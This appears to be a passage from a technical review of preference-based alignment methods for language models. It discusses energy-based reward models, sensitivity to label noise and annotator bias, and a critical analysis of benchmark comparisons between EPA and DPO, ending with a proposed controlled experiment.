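Another approach leaves the preference model alone and adjusts the scores afterwards. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, by Anamika Lochab and Ruqi Zhang, starts from a reward model that a developer has already trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. For a response with embedding $e$, a small added network $f$ defines a probability distribution over its possible scores $r$:

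$$p(r \mid e) = \frac{e^{f(e,r)}}{\int e^{f(e,r')}\,dr'}.$$

Lochab and Zhang train $f$ on the reward model's own scores. They first discard the pairs in which the reward model contradicts the human label, about a quarter of the data. They then add a little random noise to each remaining score and use noise contrastive estimation to train $f$ to distinguish the noisy score from other values drawn near the original. To score a new response, the method normally starts from the reward model's score and moves step by step to a value that is more likely under $f$. If the original score is outside a normal range, the search starts from a random value instead.

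An Energy-Based Reward Model covers the possible scores of one response, while the Infinite Preference Model, which is also energy-based, covers all possible responses to a prompt. The Energy-Based Reward Model doesn't address uncompared responses in DPO, and its results aren't evidence for or against EPA.

On the Reward Model Benchmark, the method raised the average score from 42.7% to 46.0%, while three ways of combining several reward models scored between 41.1% and 41.9%. The largest gain was on pairs that test harmlessness, from 52.1% to 58.1%. The original reward model was weak, with an average score below the 50% expected from guessing. Lochab and Zhang also report that policies trained on the adjusted scores earned higher rewards and took longer to start exploiting the reward model's errors.

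The benchmark gains were not measured in a test with flipped labels. The method's main defence against wrong labels is to discard labels that conflict with the reward model, which works only if the reward model is right. If it has learned annotators' mistakes, the filter keeps the wrong labels and removes correct ones.

### Small changes in near-certain preferences

Even without wrong labels, a model may estimate an extreme probability slightly too high or too low. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A beating B equal the odds of A beating C times the odds of C beating B. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows how much a small error in an extreme probability for one pair can change the probability for another.

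Suppose a dataset implies that A beats C with probability 0.99 and C beats B with probability 0.02. Two training runs both learn the 0.02 exactly, but one learns 0.9999 instead of 0.99 and the other learns 0.9801.

| A beats C | Odds | C beats B | Odds | Implied odds of A over B | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 0.02 | 1/49 | 204 | 0.995 |
| 0.9801 | 49.3 | 0.02 | 1/49 | 1.01 | 0.50 |

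(The paper prints 0.96 for the first result, but its own formula gives 0.995.) One model is almost sure that A is better than B, and the other has no opinion. If $p_1$ is the probability that A beats C and $p_3$ the implied probability that A beats B, a small error in $p_1$ grows by a factor of

$$\frac{p_3(1-p_3)}{p_1(1-p_1)},$$

which is about 22 at the dataset's values. Such extreme cases are uncommon. If every combination of the two known probabilities were equally likely, the factor would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in 0.3%.

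Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity arises in any preference model that applies a smooth, increasing curve to reward differences, so replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's doesn't prevent it. The Infinite Preference Model gives pairs the same odds as Bradley-Terry, so it has the same problem. A General Preference Model with enough dimensions can fit the comparison between A and B separately, but only if the data include it.

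The reward gap between A and C is 9.2 in one run and 3.9 in the other, a difference of 5.3. The gap between A and B differs by the same 5.3, so the disagreement between the runs is not amplified in terms of rewards. It was already large but looked small when expressed in probabilities. This disagreement matters for DPO because, with $\beta = 1$, it changes the ratio of A's probability to B's by a factor of about 200.

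Label flips make such differences much harder to detect. With 20% of labels flipped, the recorded probabilities are 0.800 and 0.788. To get a standard error as small as the difference between the two cases, a developer needs about 50 comparisons of A with C when the labels are clean, but over 1,100 with the flips. cDPO's bias is useful here because it limits the fitted gap for a compared pair. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the gap can't exceed $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$, even if one response always wins.

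### EPA and the General Preference Model

None of these noise experiments trained EPA or a General Preference Model, so they provide no evidence that either is robust to wrong labels, though their loss functions suggest how each might respond.

In EPA, a flipped label swaps the chosen response with the strong negative. The comparisons with borrowed responses remain correct, because even the worse of the two responses answers the prompt. But EPA orders the two responses with the DPO loss, whose best gap shrinks exactly as before. Wrong labels also shrink the gap in the Infinite Preference Model. If 20% of the records of overall favourites name one of the other two responses at random instead of the true favourite, A's share in the usual example falls from 67% to 57%, and its fitted gap falls from 1.39 to 0.96.

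A General Preference Model can also learn the distortion that flipped labels cause. For the responses with rewards of $\ln 16$, $\ln 4$ and 0, flips leave log-odds of 0.75 for the first over the second, 0.75 for the second over the third, and 1.18 for the first over the third. Huang and colleagues' method splits such log-odds into a ranking and a cycle. Here it gives a cyclic part of 0.11, although the true preferences have none. A developer could apply the rDPO correction to such a model, since the formula needs only the loss for each of the two possible labels.

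### Systematic bias

Random flips average out in a large dataset, apart from pulling win rates towards 50%, but errors that favour one kind of response do not. Suppose response A's true reward is $\ln 4$ higher than B's, but B is longer and annotators' preference for length adds $\ln 8$ to B's apparent reward. A then wins only a third of the recorded comparisons, and collecting more labels only makes the developer more confident in the wrong reward. rDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ widens B's false lead, because it assumes that random flips raised A's win rate from 22% to 33%.

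In simulations, Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of error at flip rates from 10% to 40%. They measured the angle between the estimated and true feature weights, which shows whether a method has learned the right relative weights, regardless of the size of the reward gaps. With correct labels, the angle was about 9 degrees. With random flips, it was 21 to 22 degrees for every method, including plain DPO, so the corrections fixed the size of the gaps but not the relative weights. When the flips depended on a feature irrelevant to quality, the angle was 32 to 34 degrees, and no correction improved on plain DPO by more than about 1.5 degrees.

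*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels in the Anthropic data so that shorter responses won more often. Once such flips reached 20%, Dr. DPO, a method designed to withstand noise, ranked test pairs less accurately than DPO. The paper's own method gives less weight to pairs whose ranking could reverse with a small change in the policy, and its accuracy declined more gradually.

A developer who suspects a particular bias can model it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance that each pair's label was flipped, using features such as length. When the simulated flips depended on the example, this method was the most accurate, while cDPO and rDPO were only moderately resilient. But Luo and colleagues point out that it recovers the true preferences only if its model of the flips is correct. A developer can't tell from the labels alone whether annotators favour long answers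 by mistake or because they find them more useful. That requires evidence without the same bias, such as comparisons between responses of equal length or questions whose answers a program can check.

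## What the benchmark comparisons show

EPA scored higher than DPO in Hong and colleagues' main comparison, and they conclude that the benchmark results validate "the theoretical superiority" of the energy-based model. But EPA also trained on responses taken from other prompts, and the ablations suggest that these responses account for much of its lead in win rate. Work by other groups suggests that tuning and the source of the responses matter at least as much as the loss.

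### How the EPA experiments worked

The EPA figures below come from the first version of the paper, dated December 2024. Hong and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. They trained small adapters on it for three epochs (passes through the data), fixed $\beta$ at 0.01, and chose each method's learning rate from three values.

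The training data came from UltraFeedback and included either all four responses to each prompt or a single pair. In both versions, the chosen response was the one GPT-4 scored highest.

The benchmarks were AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 graded answers in 80 single-turn and 80 multi-turn conversations. Each method's results come from whichever of its three end-of-epoch checkpoints scored highest on MT-Bench.

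### EPA against other losses

These are the results for training on pairs:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.16 | 5.47 | 6.44 |
| KTO | 12.62 | 11.29 | 7.21 |
| IPO | 12.97 | 10.13 | 7.31 |
| NCA | 14.64 | 11.27 | 7.39 |
| DPO | 17.43 | 15.24 | 7.55 |
| EPA, two weak negatives | 19.20 | 19.26 | 7.71 |

DPO came closest to EPA. EPA's raw win rate was 4.0 points higher, but its lead fell to 1.8 points after the correction for length, which suggests that EPA's answers were longer.

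With all four responses to each prompt, EPA had a larger lead in win rate and almost none on MT-Bench:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCA | 15.08 | 11.85 | 7.28 |
| DPO with the Plackett-Luce model | 15.95 | 14.68 | 7.57 |
| InfoNCA | 17.30 | 16.25 | 7.50 |
| EPA, two weak negatives | 22.03 | 21.44 | 7.58 |

The extra responses helped little without weak negatives. The Plackett-Luce version of DPO, which learns from the whole ranking, had a lower win rate than ordinary DPO trained on pairs.

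The low scores of IPO and KTO are weak evidence against those methods. Hong and colleagues fixed $\beta$ because it is part of the objective that all the methods are meant to optimize. This makes sense for DPO and EPA, which both estimate the Bradley-Terry reward. But a value suited to DPO doesn't suit IPO, which replaces the reward with a win rate. In the original IPO loss, a $\beta$ of 0.01 sets a target of 50 for the log-ratio gap, which means multiplying the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $e^{50}$.

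### What the weak negatives contribute

Hong and colleagues varied the number of strong negatives (rejected responses to the same prompt) and weak negatives (responses to other prompts).

| Strong negatives | Weak negatives | Length-controlled win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9.37 | 6.57 |
| 1 | 0 (DPO) | 17.43 | 7.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 21.14 | 7.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.20 | 7.71 |
| 1 | 6 | 16.63 | 7.57 |
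| 3 | 0 (InfoNCA) | 17.30 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 22.03 | 7.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 21.31 | 7.58 |
| 3 | 6 | 24.01 | 7.35 |
| 3 | 8 | 24.54 | 7.19 |
| 3 | 10 | 23.58 | 7.43 |

Training with only weak negatives barely improved on the starting model, since the policy could already mostly distinguish relevant answers from irrelevant ones. With three strong negatives and no weak ones, the EPA loss did no better than DPO with a single rejected response, but adding two weak negatives raised its win rate by 4.7 points.

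According to the theorem behind EPA, the estimation error vanishes as the numbers of preferred responses and negatives grow. On paired data, however, EPA's win rate fell as the number of weak negatives rose from one to six, and ended below DPO's. A likely reason is that the weak negatives dilute the strong one. At the start of training, every response has an equal share in the denominator of the loss, so a strong negative has a weight of 1/2 in DPO but only 1/8 alongside six weak negatives. The highest win rate of all came from using three strong negatives and eight weak ones, which gives the strong negatives a combined weight of 1/4.

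The best variant also differs between the two benchmarks. Across the eight versions of EPA with both kinds of negative, the correlation between win rate and MT-Bench score is −0.66. On pairs, the version with one weak negative had the highest win rate but scored below DPO on MT-Bench. The main comparison used two weak negatives, the only setting on pairs that clearly beat DPO on both benchmarks.

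### DPO with the same negatives

A developer can also use weak negatives with DPO. Hong and colleagues added copies of the dataset in which a borrowed response replaced the rejected one, and treated each new pair as an ordinary comparison.

| Loss | Weak negatives | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 17.43 | 15.24 | 7.55 |
| DPO | 1 | 18.99 | 17.00 | 7.37 |
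| EPA | 1 | 21.14 | 20.55 | 7.29 |
| DPO | 2 | 18.49 | 18.72 | 7.42 |
| EPA | 2 | 19.20 | 19.26 | 7.71 |

When EPA and DPO both use two weak negatives, EPA's lead in raw win rate shrinks from 4.0 points to 0.5, and its lead in length-controlled win rate shrinks from 1.8 to 0.7. Its MT-Bench lead grows from 0.16 to 0.29. When both use one weak negative, EPA leads by 2.2 points in length-controlled win rate and trails slightly on MT-Bench. Weak negatives therefore explain much, but not all, of EPA's win-rate advantage over DPO.

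A preference dataset leaves some rewards undetermined because it never compares certain responses. Adding weak negatives to DPO creates pairs that compare more of them, which links the change to the maximum likelihood estimate. The comparison with this version of DPO also comes closest to holding the data constant while changing the loss. Hong and colleagues argue instead that it can neither support nor refute their case, because they see no obvious theoretical link between adding weak negatives and the maximum likelihood estimate of either model.

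This control is imperfect, however, because each copy of the dataset adds as many training steps per epoch as the original. DPO with two weak negatives therefore took three times as many steps as EPA. The extra steps may have hurt DPO, which overfits sooner.

### Adding a margin or weights

Hong and colleagues also tested several published modifications of DPO and applied two of them, a constant margin and on-policy weighting, to EPA. On-policy weighting gives more influence to pairs of responses that the current policy is likely to generate.

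| Modification | DPO win rate (%) | EPA win rate (%) | DPO MT-Bench | EPA MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.43 | 19.20 | 7.55 | 7.71 |
| On-policy weighting | 21.90 | 22.80 | 7.56 | 7.61 |
| Constant margin | 22.33 | 23.00 | 7.67 | 7.68 |

Win rates here are length-controlled. The margin raised DPO's win rate by 4.9 points, almost three times the gain from switching to EPA. DPO with a margin also beat plain EPA by 3.1 points and trailed EPA with a margin by only 0.7 points. Among the other modifications, SimPO reached 20.57% and a length penalty 19.10%. CPO, which drops the reference model and adds imitation of the chosen responses, reached 13.63%.

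Hong and colleagues call a comparison between modified DPO and plain EPA "apples to oranges", since a developer can apply the same modifications to both. That objection is fair for comparing preference models, but for a developer choosing a loss, a margin has the advantage of needing no extra responses.

The comparisons also suggest that adding a margin has a similar effect to adding strong negatives. A margin of 1.4 multiplies the rejected response's term in the denominator by $e^{1.4} \approx 4$, as if there were four such responses. The same arithmetic suggests that weak negatives partly reproduce the effect of a margin. At the start of training, the weight on raising the chosen response's log-probability is 0.50 for DPO, 0.80 for DPO with a margin of 1.4, and 0.75 for EPA with two weak negatives. With $\beta$ at 0.01, these weights change slowly, so they stay higher for EPA and DPO with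 a margin than for plain DPO for some time.

If the two changes have partly the same effect, their benefits should overlap. They do overlap a little, since the margin added 4.9 points to DPO and 3.8 to EPA. The two changes can also reinforce each other. In further runs, larger margins combined with more weak negatives tended to give higher win rates.

### Reward, KL divergence and overfitting

A policy can score well on a benchmark by moving far from the reference model, which the KL-regularized objective penalizes. Hong and colleagues therefore trained EPA and DPO with seven values of $\beta$, from 0.01 to 0.5, and compared reward with KL divergence. They used GPT-4's scores on the 80 single-turn MT-Bench prompts as the reward and estimated the divergence from 20 responses per prompt. EPA generally had higher reward than DPO at high KL divergence, but the two were indistinguishable at low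 divergence.

This pattern is consistent with the theoretical argument for EPA, because a policy that stays near the reference model can't move much probability onto responses that nobody has compared. It is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that weak negatives regularize training, since such a policy is also unlikely to overfit.

The training curves favour the second explanation. Hong and colleagues measured the MT-Bench score five times per epoch. DPO's score began to fall rapidly after the first epoch, while EPA's peaked at the end of the second and then declined more slowly. Raheja and Pochhi argue that DPO tends to overfit because its derivation builds in the KL penalty only at the optimal policy, so nothing enforces the penalty before training reaches that policy. EPA's higher peak also took roughly four times as much computation to reach, because it came after about twice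 as many epochs, with twice as many responses to process per prompt.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) offers evidence that such differences in training can matter more than differences in theory. Methods that optimize the win rate directly have a sound objective but underperform in practice because it is hard to optimize. Across the methods studied, success at optimization predicted performance better than choices that change the objective's ideal solution. The preference model is one of those choices, so a better one may bring no visible benefit if training stops far from the objective's optimum.

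### A cost in mathematics

Preference training sometimes weakens other abilities, an effect known as the alignment tax. Hong and colleagues checked for it with GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and Winograd (working out what a pronoun refers to).

| Model | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | Winograd (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.1 | 59.8 | 80.0 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 59.3 | 79.0 |
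| EPA | 41.9 | 59.1 | 79.0 |

DPO raised the model's score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, by about four points, and EPA left it unchanged. Each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the 4.4-point difference between the methods is about 2.2 times its own standard error. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that EPA may have the higher alignment tax. They add that these tests correlate less well with human preference than AlpacaEval and MT-Bench do, so a method that follows preferences more aggressively might score lower on them. The result still counts against EPA for a developer who wants a model that is good at mathematics.

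### How much the scores can support

Every result except the reward and training curves, which used two random seeds, comes from a single training run. The tables of win rates and MT-Bench scores have no error bars, but the error in the win rates can be roughly estimated. If each of the 805 AlpacaEval verdicts is a simple win or loss, a win rate near 17% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 1.9 points. EPA's raw lead of 4.0 points over DPO is about two standard errors, and its length-controlled lead of 1.8 points is slightly less than one. The real error from the choice of prompts is probably smaller because both policies answered the same prompts, but this estimate leaves out the variation between training runs.

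Choosing checkpoints by MT-Bench score makes every method's MT-Bench result look better than it would on new questions. The AlpacaEval results come from these same checkpoints, although the two benchmarks rank the EPA variants in almost opposite orders.

GPT-4 scored both the training responses and the MT-Bench answers, and GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval. Hong and colleagues chose MT-Bench partly because using the same judge tests whether the policy learned the preferences in its training data. They included AlpacaEval because its results correlate highly with human preference. But no people judged these policies, so a bias shared by GPT-4 models, such as one toward a certain length or format, could have influenced both the training and the tests. The results also cover only one base model of one size.

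### How other comparisons rank the losses

The ranking of IPO's squared loss and DPO's logistic loss can depend heavily on the setup. In the EPA experiments, DPO's win rate was 4.5 points higher than IPO's. On the same benchmark, IPO was 2.8 points ahead of DPO in Cao and colleagues' label-noise experiments with Llama 3 8B. On summarization, Agarwal and colleagues, who were testing theory rather than promoting a loss, also found that the squared loss did better, but an earlier study that tuned $\beta$ for each loss found little difference.

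Scores for the same loss vary even more. Cao and colleagues reported a length-controlled win rate of 28.5% for DPO on Mistral 7B, compared with 17.4% in the EPA experiments, although both groups used UltraFeedback prompts. That 11-point difference is six times EPA's lead over DPO, and it comes from something other than the loss. A ranking of methods is therefore informative only when the same group has trained all of them on the same data and tuned them with equal care.

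### Offline and online data

That "something" may well be the source of the responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested its effect by training policies with the same loss, IPO, on different data. The offline policies learned from a fixed dataset of comparisons, while the online policies generated new responses throughout training, which a preference model labelled.

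That preference model was trained on the same dataset as the offline policies, so the online policies had no additional human judgments to learn from. If the labels had been the main limit on performance, online and offline training might have performed about equally well.

The experiments covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations. A separate "golden" preference model judged each policy against a fixed baseline. In both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, because the policy began to exploit errors in what it had learned. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally did better, and their peak win rate was higher on all four tasks. The gap was widest on summarization and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training but used a single fixed setting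 for online training, which gave the offline policies an advantage in that respect.

They then looked for the cause:

- Offline data might cover too narrow a range of responses, or contain responses of poor quality. Neither explanation could convincingly account for the gap by itself.
- Offline policies might be worse at recognizing the better response. In fact they were better at it than online policies, but they wrote worse responses.
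- The contrastive loss might be at fault, or the policy might be too small. The gap persisted with a non-contrastive loss and with larger policies.

Offline training improved most when it used responses similar to those the starting policy would write, which mimics the first stage of online training.

A better preference model should make a policy's implied rewards more accurate on the compared pairs, but Tang and colleagues found little correlation between this accuracy and the quality of the policy's responses. Whichever preference model is used offline, improving its fit to a fixed dataset may therefore do little to improve those responses.

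The finding about coverage is harder to reconcile with theory. Raheja and Pochhi call the choice between online and offline data perhaps the most consequential one in preference training, and they attribute its importance to coverage. They cite a theorem that offline contrastive methods such as DPO and IPO need data covering the responses of every possible policy, while online reinforcement learning needs to cover only those of the optimal policy. The theorem describes the worst case, however, and the experiments indicate that a lack of variety in the data was not the main problem on these four tasks. This also weakens the practical case for EPA, whose theoretical advantage over DPO concerns responses missing from the data.

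Tang and colleagues matched the policies by KL divergence, not by computation, so their comparison doesn't account for the separate preference model and constant sampling that online training needs. They also didn't test state-of-the-art models. A developer restricted to offline training can still use part of the result by generating the responses with the starting policy before collecting the labels.

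### An experiment that would isolate the preference model

EPA and DPO use the same loss on pairs without borrowed responses. The preference models can lead to different training only when each chosen response is compared with at least two negatives. A fair test would therefore give every prompt several responses and choose the borrowed ones in advance.

One group of policies would train with EPA, which treats the chosen response's win over all its negatives as a single event. Another would train with DPO on separate pairs of the same chosen response and negatives. Averaging the DPO loss over a prompt's pairs within each batch would keep the number of training steps equal. The two preference models agree on the probability that one response beats another, so the experiment would test whether it is better to fit a single choice among all the responses or a separate choice for each pair.

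Each loss should get the same number of trials for tuning $\beta$, the learning rate and any margin. Checkpoints should be chosen on prompts that appear in neither benchmark. Training with several random seeds would show how much the results vary between runs, and repeating the experiment on models of several sizes would show whether a difference persists as models get larger.

People should then compare the two policies' answers directly, without knowing which policy wrote which. If they prefer one policy's answers 55% of the time, about 800 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If they prefer them 52% of the time, about 4,900 are needed. If each policy is instead compared with GPT-4 Turbo, detecting a difference in win rates as small as EPA's length-controlled lead would take roughly 7,500 prompts, nine times as many as AlpacaEval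 has.

Two more experiments would help explain the result. One would repeat the whole comparison with responses written by the starting policy, to measure the effect of the data source as well as the loss. The other would use simulated annotators and a known reward, so that researchers could calculate the KL-regularized objective directly and leave some kinds of response out of the comparisons. If EPA's advantage comes from determining rewards that DPO leaves undetermined, its lead should grow as more kinds of response are left out, and shrink when DPO trains on the same borrowed negatives.
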